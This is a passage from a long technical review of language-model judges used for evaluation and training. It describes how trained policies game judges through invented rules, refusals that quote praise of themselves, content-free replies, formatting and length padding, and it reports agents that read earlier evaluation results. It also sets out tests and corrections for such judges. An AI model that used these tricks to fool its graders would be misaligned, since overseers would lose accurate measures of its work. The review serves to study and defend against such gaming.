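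Still, the result shows that a policy trained against a small judge can learn to mislead much larger ones. The policy learns whatever tricks its judge accepts, and if they are crude, a better judge will often reject them. But when the training judge rejects crude tricks, it rewards only answers that pass its reasoning, and those are more likely to pass another judge's too. Wang saw a hint of this in arithmetic, where the wrong answers that had fooled larger judges were more likely to fool a judge from another family.

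Liu and colleagues didn't report how their non-reasoning judges scored the same refusals, so their results don't show that the larger judges were easier to fool than smaller ones. An invented rule can sway only a judge that takes rules into account, so a weak judge might have scored the refusals low because they contained no essay. If so, this would be the clearest case yet of a stronger judge having a larger attack surface. Grading the existing answers with judges of several sizes would be enough to test this.

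### Reasoning, or resemblance to the gold judge?

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out why the gold judge's scores rose with some and fell with others. In the table, "imitated" means the judge learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, and lengths are averages.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
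| 14B, no reasoning, given written criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning not imitated | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning not imitated | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, imitated reasoning of 43 tokens | 79.9 | Fell |
| 8B, imitated reasoning of 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below the 982-token judge |
| 4B, imitated long reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, imitated reasoning of 982 tokens | 89.3 | Very high |

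Judges' agreement on ordinary answers barely predicted how the gold judge would score the policies they trained. Three judges had an agreement of about 86, but the gold judge ended up giving their policies low, middling and very high scores. The judge with the highest agreement used criteria that the gold judge had written for each request, yet the scores of the policies it trained fell.

Reasoning alone did not produce the high scores either. Judges that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning, without seeing the gold judge's reasoning, did no better than judges that didn't reason. Liu and colleagues conclude that training an effective judge requires access to the gold judge's reasoning.

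The refusals suggest a less favorable interpretation. A judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning probably also picks up its blind spots, including a tendency to accept invented rules. When a policy finds such a blind spot, both judges' scores rise and the gaming goes undetected. With the other judges, the policy found weaknesses that the gold judge didn't share, so the scores diverged and the gaming was visible. *Checking the Checkers* offers a similar interpretation, that reasoning judges moved the gaming to the gold judge.

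The two interpretations are compatible. Imitating the reasoning may have removed the judge's cruder weaknesses and left those it shared with its teacher. Shared weaknesses can't fully explain why the refusals worked, because the refusals also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not the judge's teacher.

### When the gold judge is wrong too

A gold judge is only another language model, so its scores leave the true quality of the answers unknown. Here the gold judge clearly misjudged some answers, giving top marks to refusals that no user would want. It also wasn't a true held-out check, because it had supplied the other judge's training data.

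The objection weakens the findings on reasoning judges more than those on non-reasoning judges. With non-reasoning judges, the gap that opened between the two scores proves that the policies exploited the judges' errors in copying the gold judge, even if the gold judge is a poor measure of quality. People might not have seen quality peak at the same point, though. With reasoning judges, the rising gold scores are no evidence of quality once the refusals appear. The slower rise over the first 700 steps may have been real improvement, but only human readers could confirm that, and Liu and colleagues report no human ratings.

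Mahmoud and colleagues made their standard less dependent on a single model. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions, with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which had been used to train the judge, then checked the same criteria. When the judge marked a criterion as met, that counted as an error only if all three models disagreed. The three models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with one another.

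By this standard, gpt-oss-120b did well as a training judge. On the medical questions, 15% to 21% of the criteria it newly credited during training were credited wrongly, with no upward trend. The share for the weaker GPT-4o-mini rose from 39% to 65%. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gains, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

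The same model therefore resisted gaming in one experiment and rewarded absurd refusals in the other. An invented rule probably has less effect when the judge checks whether an answer mentions a particular symptom than when it gives an overall score. The policies and the amount of training also differed.

In *Checking the Checkers*, training with gpt-oss-120b made answers more complete, which the training judge's criteria rewarded, but also less accurate and less concise. Even three independent models missed these losses when they used the same criteria. Judges that compared whole answers without the criteria preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

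### Creative writing, where reasoning judges did worse

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran a similar experiment on short stories and found the opposite. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of stories to predict which story in each pair Reddit users had voted for. It was right 79% of the time on new pairs. They then trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the gold judge's choices, some reasoning first and some answering immediately.

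The policies were trained with DPO, using the judge's choice between two new stories for each prompt. Each policy received an Elo rating based on the gold judge's comparisons between policies.

The reasoning judges predicted the gold judge's choices better at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained against the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak. Its lead across all eight averaged 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons. The policies trained against reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60.

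In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. Some of that fall is noise, since the gold rating had been 577 ten steps earlier.

Training a reasoning judge for 300 steps instead of 250 raised its accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the policy trained with the 300-step judge was worse. This supports the hypothesis that stronger judges are more vulnerable to gaming if "stronger" means more accurate, though it is a single comparison.

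When judges answered immediately, larger ones produced a higher-rated 4-billion-parameter policy. Its best ratings averaged 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 with an 8-billion one and 1,630 with a 14-billion one. Larger size helped less consistently among reasoning judges, where the policy rated slightly higher with the 8-billion judge (1,488) than with the 14-billion one (1,437).

Some evidence also suggested that the gap between policy and judge matters. Against the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, while the two smaller policies were near their best when training ended. Against the judge that answered immediately, larger policies got higher ratings.

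Raychev's results on reasoning conflict less with Liu's than they seem to. Raychev's reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning alone, without a gold judge's reasoning to imitate, and such judges failed in Liu's experiment too. In both experiments, the judges that did best worked in the same way as the gold judge. Liu's gold judge reasoned before scoring and gave higher scores to policies trained by judges that had copied its reasoning, while Raychev's answered immediately and favoured policies trained by judges that did the same.

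Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that shared preferences might account for part of the advantage. When they gave 80 pairs of stories to a different judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it preferred the policy trained without reasoning in 42, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of that policy's stories began with the same line. The gold judge still rated them highly, so its ratings may reflect a preference for a formula more than the quality of the writing.

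### Whether reasoning makes a judge less superficial

In tests on fixed answers, judges mostly do better with reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 as a judge by lengthening the worse answer and making other irrelevant changes. When they swapped the order of two answers, the judge's consistency was 83.4% without reasoning and 91.3% with it. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred one of the answers, consistency was 86.6% without reasoning and 91.8% with it.

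Reasoning helps only judges that are capable enough to use it. On difficult chat comparisons, it raised accuracy from 60% to 79% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 47% to 60% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The 0.6-billion-parameter model stayed below 50%, the level of guessing, with or without reasoning. This may be why Liu's smallest reasoning judge gave less protection than the larger ones.

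Among larger models, it is unclear whether reasoning affects how easily a judge is misled. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* measured how often a misleading feature turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The average over twelve features was 10% to 12% for three reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini) and 12% for Kimi K2, which does not reason before answering. For attractive formatting, the feature closest to the hypothesis, the rate was 14% to 22% for the reasoning models and 12% for Kimi K2.

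Reasoning may also create its own weakness. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models judged factual content more robustly than ordinary models but could still be swayed by claims about majority opinion and appeals to authority. When the researchers inserted a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two answers, the reasoning models chose the later answer more often, apparently because it looked like a considered correction. Liu's policy used a related trick when it presented its own praise as someone else's assessment. But in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, a similar phrase overturned 9% to 12% of the three reasoning models' correct verdicts and 9% of Kimi K2's, so the weakness may not be limited to judges that reason.

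## Choosing, testing and correcting a judge

A judge's size, price and benchmark accuracy don't reliably show how easily a policy can game it on a particular task. An evaluator choosing between an expensive judge and a cheap one should therefore test both on that task, with the prompt, scoring scale and software that the real evaluation will use. If the judge will only rank a fixed set of answers, its agreement with people may be enough to choose by. If developers will use its scores for selection or training, the evaluator also needs to know how often it accepts wrong answers.

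### Tests to run before choosing

An easy first test is to give the judge matched pairs that differ only in format. Soumik published 375 matched pairs, including 50 that test markdown, with a script for scoring new judges. Running the markdown pairs in both orders takes 100 calls. Pairs made from the task's own answers are better, because the judges' preferences varied with topic. A strong format preference is a reason to remove formatting before judging, but not necessarily to reject the judge, since greater accuracy can outweigh it.

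Replies without content are equally easy to test. The list should include the ten that Zhao and colleagues used and the lone "{" that one 2026 model accepted on most problems. The highest acceptance rate for any single reply is what matters, not the average.

Plausible wrong answers make a more informative test of a judge. They should come from the policy that the judge will score, and the evaluator must confirm that they are wrong without relying on the judge. With two judges, the evaluator should set the thresholds so that both accept the same share of right answers, and then compare their false-positive rates.

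Even a perfect result on this test leaves room for error. If a judge's true false-positive rate is f and the answers are independent, the chance that it accepts none of n wrong answers is (1 − f)^n. The highest rate that would still give a perfect result 5% of the time is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. A judge that accepts none of 96 wrong answers could therefore have a true rate of about 3.1%. At that rate, it would accept at least one of 16 wrong answers 39% of the time. To show with the same confidence that this risk is below 5%, the evaluator would need about 935 wrong answers without a single acceptance.

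In each of Gozel's two commit-first runs on the interval task, none of the 96 programs was both faulty and highly scored. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the programs were all correct by the end, so the judge scored fewer than 96 faulty ones in each run. Both runs also covered the same task.

The evaluator should also ask each judge to solve a sample of the tasks, since the results predicted where Gozel's judges would fail. Twelve attempts cost about 3 pence with Haiku and 15 pence with Opus, so there is little reason to stop at three per task. A judge that solves a task three times out of three could still have a true success rate as low as 37%, while twenty out of twenty would put the rate above 86%.

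Differences between judges can also be too small to measure. With 400 shared comparisons, Soumik could reliably detect only changes of about 4 to 5 percentage points or more in agreement with people. An evaluator who can't tell two judges apart on a test of that size may as well choose the cheaper one, provided neither is easier to fool.

The wording of the judge's instructions should be tested separately. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four inexpensive judges decide whether an AI agent had broken a written safety policy. They then reworded the policy, and three annotators confirmed that its meaning had not changed. They also ran the original prompt three times to get a baseline for how often verdicts change at random. Rewording reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that baseline, and moving the exceptions to the front caused the most reversals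 for three of the four judges. The frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol showed no reversals beyond its baseline, which favours the stronger judge, although 31% of the reversals it did show were on clear-cut cases.

If the evaluator changes the judge's prompt after seeing the results, the final test needs fresh examples. Otherwise the results will overstate how well the judge agrees with human labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, one judge matched human labels far more often on its tuning set than on the full set.

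### Correcting for length and format

The simplest correction is to convert every answer to plain text before the judge reads it. This needs no extra judge calls and stops a policy from raising its score by adding markdown. But it also removes tables and code blocks that help readers, and it does not correct for length or tone. Soumik recommends the conversion but did not measure its effect.

If the answers have to keep their formatting, a regression can estimate how much of a system's win rate comes from presentation. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for length on AlpacaEval. They modelled the probability that the judge prefers a system's answer to the benchmark's fixed baseline answer as

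P(win) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(ΔL/s) + ψγ),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Here θ is the system's general advantage over the baseline, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the effect of length for this system. The tanh function levels off, so that an enormous length difference counts for little more than a large one. The last term allows for instructions that are harder or easier for the baseline.

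The researchers fit this equation to the judge's verdicts, set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. Suppose a system is as good as the baseline (θ = 0), but its answers are one standard deviation longer and φ is 0.8. If we ignore the last term, its raw win rate is logistic(0.8 × 0.76), or about 65%, and its win rate without the length term is 50%.

The correction worked well against simple padding. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when told to be concise to 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

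A developer could game the correction by having a system cut short the answers it was bad at. The regression would then attribute its losses to length and raise its score. Dubois and colleagues limited the size of φ to prevent this. The method also fails when a system's answers are always longer than the baseline's by a similar amount, because the regression then can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this problem and suggests prompting the system for some shorter and some longer answers.

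Style control extends the idea to markdown. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley–Terry model behind Arena's ranking:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ·z).

Each β is a model's strength. The vector z lists the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages, and γ gives each feature's weight. The length entry is the difference divided by the combined length, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as 0.02 and 40 against 20 as 0.33. All models share the same weights, whereas Dubois and colleagues estimated a separate length effect for each system.

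Length mattered much more than markdown. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most frontier models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. *RSI Arena* fitted the same statistical model to two rounds of its own votes and got length weights of 0.17 and 0.39, compared with Arena's 0.25 in 2024. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but an evaluator should still estimate the weights from the judge's own verdicts rather than borrow them from human voters.

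These regressions can overcorrect because they can't separate wins due to length alone from wins by answers that were both longer and better. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which also controls for emojis and positive tone, has the same limitation. The regressions also correct only for features that someone has chosen to measure. The constant reply had an 86.5% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo even after the length correction, and Liu's policies came close to o3 with style control switched on. The regressions adjust a ranking after the verdicts are in, so they don't change the reward that a policy receives in training.

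### Better prompts, or a better judge?

Soumik compared nine ways of debiasing a judge through its prompt or by combining several verdicts. One of the two best methods asks for step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The other, called Combined Budget, asks for the same analysis plus scores on five criteria, runs the prompt once with the answers in each order, and declares a tie if the two verdicts disagree. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human labels on MT-Bench's ordinary chatbot answers and on LLMBar's deliberately misleading pairs.

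| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain prompt | LLMBar, step by step | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |

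With the combined prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% on MT-Bench for about $0.001 a verdict, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% for about $0.015. The 1.5-point difference is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the cheaper judge was better, but Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 15 times as much with no measurable improvement on ordinary answers.

LLMBar is closer than MT-Bench to what a judge faces under gaming, and the ranking changed on it. Claude with step-by-step analysis did best, at 87.0%. The combined prompt made three of the five judges worse, mainly because of its rule for ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so extra ties often matched their labels. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie is always wrong there. Judging each pair in both orders without the other changes lowered accuracy on LLMBar for all five judges, by up to 11 points.

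Better agreement also didn't mean less bias. The combined prompt left Gemini Pro's markdown preference almost unchanged (+0.74, from +0.76) and slightly raised Claude's (+0.73, from +0.68). Step-by-step analysis reduced these preferences to +0.60 and +0.49, but it turned GPT-4o's slight preference for shorter answers into a preference for longer ones (from −0.04 to +0.26). An evaluator who adopts one of these prompts therefore needs to repeat the matched-pair test using that prompt. The judges and prices date from 2025, so the comparison is more useful for its method than for deciding which judge to use.

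### Pairwise or pointwise, and how many points

Pairwise judges seem easier to sway than pointwise ones. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of MT-Bench answers and had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing the facts. Four open judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers directly, and in 9% when they scored each from 1 to 7. Size made no consistent difference. The larger Llama judge changed its pairwise preference more often than the smaller one (38% against 33%), and the larger Qwen judge less often (32% against 38%).

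Part of the reason is that a pairwise judge rarely rates two answers as equally good. When both answers in a pair followed their instructions equally well, the judges called a tie in 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, but gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs when scoring them separately. If two answers don't differ in anything important, a pairwise judge chooses by tone. Tripathi and colleagues also made the answers of three low-ranked systems more assertive, and the systems rose much further in a pairwise ranking than in one based on separate scores.

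Pointwise judging is not always better, though. A judge that gives most answers the same score will miss small improvements as well as small distractions. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) found that small judges were close to guessing when they scored one reasoning trace at a time but were much steadier when they compared two. A small judge may therefore need pairwise comparison to work at all, while a stronger one can do without it. The choice between the two methods matters most in training, where Kenton and colleagues found that a policy learned to fool a pairwise judge faster than a pointwise one.

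For separate scores, the evaluator also has to choose a scale. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score 15,406 answers as accept or reject, from 1 to 5, and from 0 to 100. They measured how finely each scale really distinguished answers by

effective levels = 1 / P(two random answers get the same score).

The judges gave mostly multiples of five on the 100-point scale, so it provided only 7 to 10 effective levels. The five-point scale provided 3 to 4, and accept-or-reject verdicts provided about 2. With accept-or-reject verdicts, at least two answers tied for best on 77% to 78% of prompts, so a developer picking the best answer would have to choose among them at random. Gondara and colleagues recommend the five-point or 100-point scale, but when they trained models on the answers each format selected, no format was detectably better.

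Evidence is mixed on which scale brings judges' scores closest to those of people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest agreement with human graders on a 0-to-5 scale and the weakest on a 0-to-10 scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that scales with negative numbers led to larger errors. Of their judge designs, 37% were off by more than 0.2 points on average (converted to a seven-point scale) when scoring from −3 to 3, compared with 10% when scoring from 0 to 100.

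None of this measures gaming. A coarse scale might help a little, because a policy can't exploit small score differences that the judge doesn't report. But it can't help when the judge is confidently wrong. One of Gozel's runs reduced the judge's score to pass or fail, and the search still ended with an evaluation score of 1.0 and a true correctness of 0.83.

Pairwise formats need balanced ordering too. When Gondara and colleagues always listed the answers in the same order, one judge picked the first of the four answers 67.5% of the time and another picked the last 44.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

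### Checks that don't depend on the judge

Widely used evaluation frameworks offer little protection against gaming by default. Gozel examined 27 judge configurations that come with eight of them, including DeepEval, LangChain and MLflow. Three were for subjective tasks, and none of the other 24 used commit-first judging. Nine told the judge to work through the problem while it could see the answer it was judging, the method that let through 71.9% of wrong answers in Zhou's experiment. Gozel traced all nine to one prompt through a typing error that had been copied with it. Thirteen gave the judge a reference answer but still left the whole verdict to the judge. Developers can change these defaults, so the configurations they end up using may differ.

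Hidden tests are the best outside check for code, if they can catch errors that the visible tests miss. Gozel calls a hidden check reachable if some faulty program fails it while passing every visible test, and 12 of the 13 hidden checks met this standard. Gozel also ran 16 deliberately broken programs through the hidden tests, which caught 15 of them. The whole experiment cost about £27 in model fees, so the main burden is the time it takes to write good tests.

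The policy must not be able to read the evaluation data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that agents with file access found the results of earlier evaluations in their workspace, which in effect gave them the answers. A program that enforces fixed rules can block this access, and it can also reject replies that contain no answer before the judge sees them.

During training, the evaluator should repeat the outside check at regular intervals. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* used a rule that would serve as an alarm. It checked 200 answers every ten steps and counted a flaw as exploited once the rate of accepted wrong answers of one type had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks.

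People can provide the outside check when a program can't. Labelling every answer is too expensive, but a small labelled sample can correct the judge's overall score. If the judge has true-positive rate TPR and false-positive rate FPR, and accepts a share p of all answers, then the share that are really good is

A = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

A pass rate of 70% from a judge with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 20% corresponds to a true rate of about 67%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) improves on this formula by estimating all three quantities together and keeping the judge's error rates within a range that the human labels support. The method's typical squared error was up to 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to 30% lower when it also grouped answers by the judge's confidence.

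The correction fails if the human labels are out of date. Suppose the policy in this example learns to fool the judge, so that the FPR rises to 60% while the true rate stays at 67%. The pass rate is now 83%, and the formula with the old error rates puts the true rate at 84%. People therefore have to label a new sample as the policy changes. Once gaming has gone far enough, no sample of reasonable size will make the corrected score reliable. After Zhou's self-play, the judge's TPR and FPR were only 6 points apart, so an error of 1 point in the pass rate would shift the corrected estimate by about 17 points.

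### Escalating uncertain cases

Escalation lets a cheap judge decide the easy cases and sends the rest to a stronger one. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) paired the decision model Jev, which costs about 4 cents per 1,000 verdicts, with GPT-6 Astra, which costs about $12. Jev sent 31% of 1,610 test pairs to GPT-6 Astra. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the cost.

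The saving depends on how good the cheap judge is at the task. On two new sets of harder problems, Jev escalated 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, and the two judges together matched GPT-6's accuracy while saving a quarter of its cost. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a weaker first judge escalated 92% to 100% of cases, which saved almost nothing.

The evaluator needs about 100 labelled examples from the task to set the confidence threshold below which to escalate the cheap judge's verdicts. A cautious threshold is worth the extra escalations. When Li, Miao and colleagues chose the threshold using the lower end of the confidence interval for accuracy instead of the estimate itself, the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy fell from about 45% to about 5%.

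*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) runs cases through three open judges, from weakest to strongest, and leaves a case undecided if no judge's confidence is high enough. With a target of 70% agreement with people, the judges decided 93% of cases, and the weakest handled over half. Stricter targets left more cases undecided.

Escalating only the verdicts a cheap judge is unsure about is a poor defence against gaming. The wrong answers that help a policy most are the ones the cheap judge confidently accepts, so they never reach the stronger judge. Jev's confidence predicted its errors less well when the wrong answer was more elaborate than the right one (AUC 0.76) than when the two matched in style (AUC 0.84). Sending a random sample of confident verdicts for a second opinion would help, but people should review some of them, because three language-model judges repeated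 nearly all of Jev's confident errors in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*.

### Tasks with no single right answer

Commit-first judging and most hidden tests don't work for essays and advice. Developers often give the judge a list of criteria instead and add up the points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that this lets a policy compensate for missing the main point by adding material nobody asked for. Its trained policies met more criteria than the untrained model but gave less appropriate answers, according to criteria from physicians that were not part of the reward. Asking the judge for one score on the whole list recovered nearly 40% of the loss, and grouping criteria so that an answer had to meet every one in a group recovered a third.

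*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a remedy that is even simpler to add. Each training step leaves out a random selection of the criteria, so no single criterion always counts toward the policy's reward. Leaving out 30% to 50% worked best, and dropping criteria with similar meanings together also helped. The paper measured success by a stronger judge's scores, so the results don't show whether people would agree.

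Tracking each criterion separately also helps, because a single total can hide uneven improvement. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a policy for 50 steps with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, at a cost of about $12. Scores improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while the policy still failed some criteria about content and facts.

| Remedy | Works without a single right answer? | Main cost |
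|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Yes | Loss of useful formatting |
| Length or style regression | Yes | Many comparisons, but no extra judge calls |
| Step-by-step analysis | Yes | Longer replies from the judge |
| Both orders | Yes, in pairwise judging | Twice as many calls |
| Ignoring random criteria | Yes, in training | No extra judge calls |
| Human sample | Yes | Readers' time, again whenever the policy changes |
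| Escalation | Yes, but weaker on prose | 41% to about 75% of the stronger judge's fee, and about 100 labels |
| Commit-first judging | No | One solution per task, and a judge that can solve it |
| Hidden tests | Rarely | Time to write and check them |

A reasonable choice for open-ended work is a pointwise judge that reads plain text and gives each answer a single overall score, while people read a sample of the answers throughout training. No one seems to have tested this combination.

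### What to disclose about the judge

An evaluation report should give readers enough detail to repeat the verdicts and to see how far they can trust them:

- **The judge and its instructions.** This means the exact model version, the date, the software version and the full prompt. A name such as "gpt-4o" can refer to different models over time, and DeepEval changed the wording of three judge prompts between two releases in 2026.
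- **The scoring format.** Gondara and colleagues ask for the format word for word, the share of ties, the way the evaluator balanced the order of answers, and the share of verdicts that the software could read.
- **Error rates on this task.** The false-positive rate means little without the true-positive rate at the same threshold, the number of wrong answers in the test and their source.
- **Stability.** Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that records how often verdicts change when the evaluator repeats the prompt or rewords it.
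- **Optimisation.** Readers need to know whether anyone selected or trained the system on this judge's scores, or on those of a related judge, and what an outside check found before and after.

*PersonalPlan* (2026), a project on teaching programming, shows that this is practical. Its three judges played no part in training the system, and none was the model that had written the training data. The researchers ran every pairwise comparison in both orders. Before using the judges, they set a minimum level of agreement and then tested the judges on 100 examples that two graduate students had graded.

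The report should also include the individual verdicts, because a ranking can look more certain than the judgments behind it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked judges for scores on five criteria and an overall verdict. Those scores explained about 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but only about 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. After the benchmark converted the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, the scores appeared to explain nearly all of the variation.
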